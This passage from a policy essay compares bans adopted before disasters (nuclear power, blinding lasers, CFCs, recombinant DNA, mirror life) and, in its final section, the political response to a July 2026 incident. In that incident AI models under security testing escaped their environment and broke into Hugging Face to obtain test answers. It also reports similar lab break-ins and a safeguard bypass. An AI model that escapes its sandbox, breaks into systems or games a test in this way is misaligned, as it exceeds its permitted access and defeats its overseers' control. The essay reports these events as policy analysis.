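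Australian senator Dee Margetts of the Greens (WA) wanted an explicit prohibition and got one covering nuclear power plants, fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing. House of Representatives Hansard's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998) records that the health minister told the House at 11.38 pm on 10 December that the Senate's amendments would strengthen the legislation. The House accepted them within minutes. A 1999 environmental law added a second federal ban.

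Coalition politicians later regretted the ban. The *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* from a 2023 Australian parliamentary inquiry blames "unseemly horse trading" and says the government accepted the ban to get its research reactor. The Australian Energy Council gives much the same account.

The debates from the time support only part of this account. The government didn't need the Greens' votes to pass the bill, because Labor, the main opposition party, had already promised to support it, and the two big parties together had a large majority in the Senate. The government had more to fear from another amendment, which would have required a public inquiry before anyone could license a new reactor at Lucas Heights. Labor, the Greens and the Australian Democrats all wanted an inquiry of some kind, but the government kept it out of the law. Accepting the ban on nuclear power stations may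 have made that easier, and the government gave up almost nothing by doing so, because nobody was planning to build one.

The nearest thing to a shock was a leaked promotional video in which the company Pangea Resources proposed storing much of the world's high-level nuclear waste in Australia. Senate Hansard's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998) shows that senators repeatedly brought up the video on 9 December. They also mentioned India's and Pakistan's recent bomb tests, but none of them named a reactor accident.

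Chernobyl may still have influenced Australia's senators. The Nightly's *The backroom deal that delivered Australia’s atomic ban* sets the decision "in the shadow of Chernobyl and French weapons testing in the Pacific". An opinion article in The Canberra Times adds the 1985 bombing of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* by French agents. Echo Education lists earlier state prohibitions in Victoria in 1983, before Chernobyl, and in New South Wales in 1986, the year it happened. Australia is therefore the weakest of these examples of a ban without an accident. Its senators did not need a new disaster to act, but they were legislating for a public that already disliked nuclear power, surely in part because of older disasters.

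### Chernobyl's effect on existing bans

Austria offers the best evidence that an accident can strengthen a ban it did not cause. Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the ban was under real threat. In 1980 more than 420,000 people signed a petition to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, while fewer than 150,000 signed a rival petition against it. The minutes of the Austrian Parliament (1985) show members still debating the plant's start-up on 21 March 1985, with demands for roll-call votes. Attempts to open the plant stopped after Chernobyl. The campaign group PLAGE began in May 1986, less than four weeks after the accident, and by 1987 opponents of a nuclear reprocessing plant across the border in Bavaria had collected 120,000 signatures in Salzburg. In 1999 parliament put the Austrian ban into a constitutional law, so lifting it now requires a two-thirds majority.

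Austria's ban was not about to be repealed when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986. Zwentendorf's supporters had lost in parliament in March 1985, and the plant's shareholders agreed that month to wind up the company, according to *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's website. The project had cost 14 billion schillings, about a billion euros. The page also says that the accident discredited nuclear power in Austria "once and for all", which seems fair as a description of opinion, but the owners had already given up on the only reactor in dispute.

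Chernobyl seems to have mattered less in Denmark. *40 gode år uden atomkraft* (2025), the campaign group VedvarendeEnergi's celebration of forty years without nuclear power, recalls that farmers had to keep cows indoors for several weeks, although the accident was more than 1,000 kilometres away. It then discusses climate change and the young industries making wind turbines, energy-saving equipment and district heating, which pressed the government to act. The group had every reason to stress Chernobyl, yet it gives much of the credit to these alternatives. Those industries grew after Denmark had ruled out nuclear power, their main low-carbon competitor, and wind supplied 58 per cent of Danish electricity generation in 2024.

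Defenders of Australia's ban rely even less on accidents. *Opposition to the bill*, a chapter from the Parliament of Australia's 2023 inquiry, begins its summary of their evidence with the argument that renewable power is cheaper and available now, and lists danger third. The Swiss campaign to keep the ban on new reactors also emphasises cost.

### The four bans in late 2026

All four restraints appear to be in force, though Denmark's is in some doubt. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Danish party proposed letting energy planners consider nuclear power. In April 2025, two of the three governing parties said they were ready to lift the ban. Courthouse News' *Long-wary Denmark cracks open door to nuclear energy* (2025) attributes the change to Russian aggression and the climate crisis. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy in Denmark* dates the start of a formal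 review to May 2025. Supporters of small modular reactors can argue that the knowledge and technology of 1985 are out of date, and lifting the ban would not require repealing a statute.

Another attempt to lift California's moratorium failed in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) describes a bill to allow newer reactor designs, which supporters justified by climate goals as AI increased demand for electricity. An amendment shortly before the hearing reduced the bill to a request for a study, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, but an Assembly committee still rejected it.

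The Australian Coalition promised nuclear power stations at the 2025 election and lost heavily, but it is trying again. World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of 1,550 people polled in October supported removing the legal restrictions. A pro-nuclear group commissioned the poll, and the question was about allowing the country to consider nuclear energy, which is easier to support than having a reactor nearby. Hannam's *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (2026) reports that Queensland's government has declined to back the Coalition's nuclear policy.

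Bans adopted without an accident have generally outlasted the limits that followed accidents. Of those later limits, Ukraine's moratorium lasted a little over three years, Swiss voters refused to extend theirs, and Italy has now legislated twice to return to nuclear power. Germany's phase-out has held, but largely because its reactors would be hard to repair.

Four cases are too few to show that bans last longer without an accident, and people remember these four partly because they survived. Two days after Austria's referendum, Montana voters gave themselves a veto over any nuclear plant in their state, but the legislature repealed that law in 2021. In 1983, Wisconsin adopted a waste condition much like California's, then dropped it in 2016.

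The four governments also gave up little by banning nuclear power. Denmark and Australia had no nuclear power stations. Austria wrote off an expensive one, but it had never supplied electricity to households, and the country gets most of its electricity from hydropower.

California is the exception, because it had working reactors as well as a ban on new ones. In 2016, PG&E agreed to close Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, by 2025. In September 2022, with the state short of power, the governor signed a law to keep the plant open, and the federal government later granted up to $1.1 billion to support it, according to the Governor of California (2026). The plan to close the plant lasted six years, with the same party in power for most of them, while the ban on new reactors has lasted fifty. Closing Diablo Canyon would have removed nearly a tenth of California's electricity, while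 lifting the ban would not have added any for years.

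## Weapons, chemicals and research restrained before a disaster

Austria, Denmark, California and Australia banned nuclear power without a new accident, but people already knew that nuclear technology could kill. Other restraints covered things that had hurt almost nobody: lasers that blind soldiers, the gas in spray cans, experiments that join DNA from different species, and a kind of bacterium that nobody has made. Supporters of these limits had to persuade people who had not yet seen the harm.

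### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure the distance to a target and to guide bombs. A beam aimed at someone's eyes can also destroy the retina, and by the 1980s writers in military journals were discussing weapons meant to do this. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few governments interested in such weapons objected, while most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Hers is an insider's account, since she was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign for a ban.

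The ICRC held four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons between 1989 and 1991. Laser engineers and eye specialists worked out what the weapons would do, and psychiatrists and surgeons compared sudden blindness with other war injuries. The ICRC needed the comparison because opponents argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. It also had trouble convincing officials that the law should limit what an army may do to enemy soldiers at all. The officials accepted that weapons should spare civilians, but that was a weak argument against lasers, which are precise and don't kill.

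In 1994 the ICRC condensed its findings into an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people joined the campaign.

The campaign against blinding lasers also benefited from public outcry over the victims of landmines. That outcry led France to ask in 1993 for a conference to review a 1980 convention restricting particularly cruel weapons. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calls the convention an "umbrella treaty" to which governments can add protocols. Sweden pressed hard for wording that would leave room for a new protocol as well. In Kingdon's terms, landmines had opened a policy window, and the campaigners against lasers had a proposal ready.

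By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed having one. Two new weapons then had an effect rather like that of a demonstration event. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says these plans discouraged the campaigners at first but ended the indifference of many ministries, which had assumed that such weapons were far off.

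In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support negotiations. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, calls this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

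The delegates needed only four half-day sessions to agree on a text, largely because they kept it narrow. Sweden had originally proposed banning any use of laser beams against people that was intended or expected to damage their eyesight seriously. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder could face a war crimes charge. The final protocol divides the problem into three parts:

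- **Weapons designed to blind.** States may not use a laser designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of its combat functions, and may not transfer one to anybody.
- **Other military lasers.** States must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people permanently, such as training their soldiers.
- **Accidents.** The ban does not cover blinding that is a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use, including its use against optical equipment.

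The last exception is awkward, because a laser fired at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without harming the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental. The protocol also allows states to build and stockpile the weapons it forbids them to use. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the chairman agreed with the four.

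The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), lists 109 parties. The American army cancelled its laser rifle while the delegates were still in Vienna, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. In the three decades since, lasers have not blinded large numbers of soldiers in any war. The protocol permits "dazzlers", which are meant to blind people only for a moment, and some armies have bought them. But as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

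She also writes that governments had not prohibited a weapon before its use in battle since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. That claim needs some qualification, because Britain put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier during the 1991 Gulf War. The ICRC described the soldier as one of the first known victims. But the injury got little attention, and it cannot explain a campaign that had begun five years earlier.

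### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. In June 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy this ozone. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and microchip manufacturing because they were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous. CFCs also hardly react with anything, so they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

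The first limits on CFCs came without any measured damage. A 1977 American law allowed the government to act on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, and regulators soon banned CFCs in most spray cans. According to Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes*, the industry complained about regulation based on pure theory. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) values the products affected by the ban at 3 billion dollars but notes that manufacturers quickly found replacements. Several other countries followed the United States. World production of CFCs levelled off, then rose again in the early 1980s as other uses grew.

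The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had taken up the problem in 1977. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs. A UNEP report to the conference shows that diplomats had already begun to draft a separate protocol with limits. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the conference authorised UNEP to start negotiations on one.

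Two months later, in May 1985, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986 and ended nine months later in Montreal, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

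### Whether the ozone hole drove the negotiators

The usual account is that the ozone hole frightened governments into acting. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, by IISD, a Canadian research institute, describes a world "struck with fear" in 1985.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the ozone hole prompted the Montreal Protocol. In his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he said that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the latitudes where most people live, and the few available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had gone down. Benedick therefore described the treaty as "preventive action on a global scale" rather than a response to any harmful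 event. Militello agrees that the *Nature* paper had a negligible effect on the negotiations.

Several scholars doubt this account. The political scientist Karen Litfin made the most detailed case against it in a 1994 book, which Parson reviews in *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997). The science of the time allowed more than one reading, depending largely on how fast people expected CFC production to grow. Litfin argued that the ozone hole made cautious readings easier to defend and reassuring ones harder, even though the negotiators claimed to be leaving it aside. Grundmann also thinks the hole influenced the talks, although it was not officially on the agenda. He credits it with changing the mind of DuPont, which signalled in 1986 that it would no longer oppose international controls.

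Litfin's argument is plausible, since people can agree not to cite an event and still have it in mind. Benedick also had some reason to prefer a story about foresight and science. But the hole clearly wasn't enough to produce a strong treaty. In February 1987, almost two years after the *Nature* paper, the Austrian diplomat chairing the talks told the *New York Times* that the largest feasible cut over the next decade was 10 to 20 per cent. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) cites the interview as evidence of how strong the opposition still was.

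Countries also reacted differently to the ozone hole. Britain, whose scientists had found it, was one of the main opponents of strict controls, along with France and Italy. European producers kept citing scientific uncertainty after American producers had come to support controls. Trade probably explains much of the difference. American companies had lost their spray-can business to regulation while European companies kept theirs, and *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) explains that the Americans wanted an international agreement to remove this disadvantage. DuPont therefore had a motive for supporting controls in 1986 that was unrelated to the ozone hole.

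The American government was divided. On 12 May 1987, four months before the signing, White House official Bledsoe (1987) reported in *Stratospheric Ozone Status* that agencies still held "somewhat differing positions". A declassified memo held by the National Security Archive more bluntly accuses the Interior Department and the White House science office of trying to prevent agreement. Public pressure was not overwhelming either. Polls are patchy, but Dialogue Earth concludes from them that Americans worried no more about ozone in the late 1980s than they later did about climate change.

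When the ozone hole was reported, countries had already adopted the Vienna Convention, diplomats were drafting a protocol, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays. Some agreement on CFCs was therefore likely even without the hole. The hole probably made the agreement stricter, and perhaps earlier, but nobody can say by how much.

The ozone hole had a much clearer effect on what followed the Montreal Protocol. An expedition was flying instruments into the hole while diplomats met in Montreal, and about two weeks after the signing it reported high chlorine levels there and the worst ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia. Benedick says this report established beyond dispute that CFCs were to blame, whereas Grundmann thinks it established the decline but not the cause. Governments agreed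 in 1990 to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The Protocol had only required countries to halve their use of these gases, so the complete phase-out owes far more to observed damage than the original treaty does.

The ozone treaties are also the most binding and durable of these restraints. Every member of the United Nations has ratified them, and the list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to more than 90. Parson reports an explanation from Patrick Szell, a British lawyer who took part in the negotiations, that supporters of controls pushed for new measures whenever public concern was high, and opponents could not undo them when it fell. Downs had observed that agencies and programmes outlast the alarm that creates them, and these negotiators seem to have planned for their measures to do the same.

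The CFC ban has had one serious breach. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a prohibited CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists restrained their own work in the 1970s on even less evidence. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in laboratory rodents. A colleague called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

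By 1973 other Californian researchers had found a simple way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them in bacteria. This demonstration event alarmed specialists who heard about it at a conference, but hardly anyone else. The specialists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

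The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Some participants now wanted to lift the pause without new rules, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm they caused, and by most accounts this helped them focus.

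Participants at the meeting agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only laboratories that received federal money, which then included almost every academic one. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none.

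The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in December 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Researchers had found that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and nobody had fallen ill. Scientists had also used the technique to make human insulin, so the restrictions had begun to hold back useful work. The rules would have been much harder to relax if Congress had made them law.

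This restraint was meant to allow time to find out whether the danger was real, and it included a way to relax the rules if it wasn't, so it should not be counted as a failure. But a limit of this kind depends on the evidence turning out as it did. If the experiments had remained frightening and also become profitable, guidelines attached to research grants might not have held.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to go further and permanently rule out making one kind of organism, mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each main type, left-handed for the building blocks of proteins and right-handed for the sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. No one can make such a cell yet, and most estimates put it at least ten years away.

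In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against trying to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them. In the worst case, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. The scientists also published a technical report of about 300 pages and asked funders not to support work aimed at creating mirror organisms unless new evidence showed that these would be safe.

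Some of the scientists who issued the warning were giving up their own plans, which made it hard to dismiss them as outsiders. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the article's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and dropped the project after studying the risks.

The response over the following year was mostly meetings and recommendations. In February 2025, attendees at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar issued a call not to create mirror life. Researchers met again in Paris in June and in Manchester in September to discuss which steps towards a mirror cell should also be off limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and Britain's Government Office for Science published a briefing on the risks. None of this was binding, and no government is known to have passed a law specifically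 on mirror life by the end of 2025.

The finished organism causes little open disagreement, but the research leading up to it causes a good deal. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against restrictions broad enough to cover such work. If scientists stop only at the last step, somebody might one day find that step easy, but stopping much earlier would mean losing medicines to prevent something that may never have been possible.

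### What stood in for a disaster

Until a disaster shows that a danger is real, people have to trust whoever warns of it. Berg and Adamala were unusually credible because they were warning against their own experiments. The ICRC had no such experiments to give up, but it had a long record in the law of war and medical evidence from four meetings. Ozone is a weaker example because, according to Grundmann, many of Rowland's colleagues thought him an extremist until the discovery of the ozone hole made him look right.

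The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a more private use of expertise. In September 1986 Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat to the ozone layer was real. This approach was possible only because five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. The other cases also involved few actors. A handful of laboratories could have attempted a mirror cell. Two blinding lasers were near sale in 1995, and by then the campaigners' main obstacle was a single government, so they had very few people to persuade.

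Campaigners also found ways to make the harm vivid. Before 1985, scientists had talked about a gradual "thinning" of the ozone layer. The later term "hole" suggested a puncture, and coloured satellite pictures seemed to show one. The campaign against laser weapons had no disaster of its own to point to. It made up for this partly by reminding people of an earlier one, with an ICRC brochure that used a picture from the gas attacks of the First World War.

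Existing treaties and grants also gave the campaigners a way to put their proposals into effect. Diplomats could attach the laser ban to the 1980 convention and the CFC limits to the Vienna Convention, while the NIH could attach its guidelines to research grants. The Option Space argues that the ozone hole worked as a warning shot only because institutions, substitutes and political support were already in place. Mirror life still has no comparable agreed text, and no body with the authority to adopt one.

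Climate change suggests that experts and vivid pictures are not enough to secure limits on a technology. Governments set up an international scientific panel on the climate in 1988, modelled on the ozone assessments, and the public has seen many floods and melting glaciers. But almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and Grundmann argued in a 2018 article that replacing them is a far bigger task than replacing CFCs. The energy economy also involves too many parties to bring together at a workshop like the one in Virginia.

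### Whether these were easy cases

An obvious objection to that comparison is that people accepted these limits because they had little to give up. This is largely true of lasers, since the armies lost some experimental weapons but kept every range-finder and guidance system they were using. Parson's review describes a general trade-off in such talks, in which each reluctant country that joins tends to weaken the terms. Negotiators weakened the laser protocol considerably to bring in the United States.

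The objection also fits recombinant DNA, where researchers gave up seven months and, after that, some convenience. It fits mirror life so far, because no one was close to making a mirror cell or had a product that needed one.

The ozone case is harder to dismiss. In 2018 Grundmann wrote that substitutes were becoming available at low cost and that the disruption was minimal. But in 2002 he had complained that people assume solved problems must have been easy. He pointed out that producers resisted for years, partly on the grounds that no affordable alternatives existed, and that the alternatives reached the market only after governments forced the change. Benedick recalls that billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs seemed to be at stake.

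The objection should be judged by what people expected to lose when they decided, since they couldn't know how it would turn out. By that standard the Montreal Protocol was a costly promise. But it is also the only one of these restraints that followed anything like a shock, so it is poor evidence that people will accept an expensive limit on foresight alone. The American ban on CFC sprays is better evidence, because it affected a large market and came eight years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Even so, the sacrifice was modest, since shoppers were already turning to products without CFCs, and roll-on deodorants and pump sprays did the same job.

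## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what followed

The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than five months ago, and governments are still deciding how to respond, whereas historians have had decades to study Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It is fairly easy to find out what people have said and proposed since the break-in, but much harder to say what it caused.

### The break-in

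Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. An AI agent is a program that carries out long series of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with anything its users download. At that point Hugging Face had called in law enforcement and did not yet know whose model the agent ran on.

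Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own and that it had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July, and a more capable unreleased model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

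The incident fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and the public learned of it at about the same time as most officials. But the harm was slight, no particular town or region suffered, and there was nothing to photograph. In those respects it was closer to a demonstration event like the cloning of Dolly.

People who work on AI safety often use the term *warning shot* for such an event, which falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger believable. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Peter Wallich, a former British government specialist, using the phrase the day after OpenAI's statement. They also recall that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". That comparison is less encouraging than those experts may have intended, because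 the accident at Three Mile Island changed few minds.

Other developers soon disclosed similar cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which models broke into real systems during security tests. CNN reported a case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach therefore had no political effect for about three months, because the people who might have reacted didn't know about it.

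### Two bills on 23 July

Two days after OpenAI's statement, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after such an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an order.

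The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and a June dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In that dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using the models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

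But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a printing date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything and eight days before OpenAI did. The break-in therefore almost certainly did not prompt the draft, though the June dispute could have. At most, the break-in affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how much attention it received.

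The dates may also explain why the bill's definitions might not cover the break-in, a gap noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A "covered incident" has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models had never been released.

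A lawyer could argue that the bill does apply. It defines red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale by then. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the test was still running. The 13 July text requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but not its definition of covered incidents, which contains the exception for testing. The drafters were probably thinking of products that go wrong when customers use them, as most people were before 21 July.

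The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the same day, would do better on this point. It would require the developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill covers any company that has trained such a model or begun to, so a developer could not avoid these requirements by not releasing its model.

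The FRONTIER Act also originated before the break-in, in a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, gives six sponsors' reasons for supporting the bill. Only one, Erin Houchin of Indiana, mentions that week's incident, which she thought "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Another, Scott Peters of California, says that input from researchers, experts and campaigners helped improve the earlier draft.

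### The calls to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anybody to slow down yet, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of pausing later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause now. Other experts Nolan cites say the companies want government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules.

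The break-in surely helped the statement attract signatures and attention, but the idea predated the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated way to pause development to 4 June. Anthropic's reason was that its models already wrote most of its code and might soon be able to build their own successors. The July statement is about the same danger. Better tools for pacing research would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment, just as a ban on Antarctic mining would not have stopped the *Bahía Paraíso* from running aground.

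Some politicians connected the two anyway. On 4 August, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement, citing the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as his reason for wanting mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Two days later, Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

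On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called the incidents "a warning shot to us all". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asks the companies to immediately negotiate a common pace and let outsiders verify it. Although the legislators had already passed laws themselves, they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

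The strongest calls for a slowdown came in the second week of September, after OpenAI had released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it had built an automated research assistant. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 12 September Amodei said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, added his support.

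The July incident did not persuade Congress to act quickly. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey on 15 September in which members of both parties expected no legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," which suggests that he did not consider the July incident such a moment.

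On 14 September President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against smothering innovation, and the House was about to recess until after the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the elections to be "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, made the next attempt on 16 September, when he brought his own kill switch bill to the Senate, but Rand Paul, another Republican, immediately stopped it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

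### What had become law by December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking record, shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action as of early September. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no new bill text had followed.

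When the break-in happened, California, New York and Illinois already required developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", a term their laws all define in the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena take its conditions one at a time:

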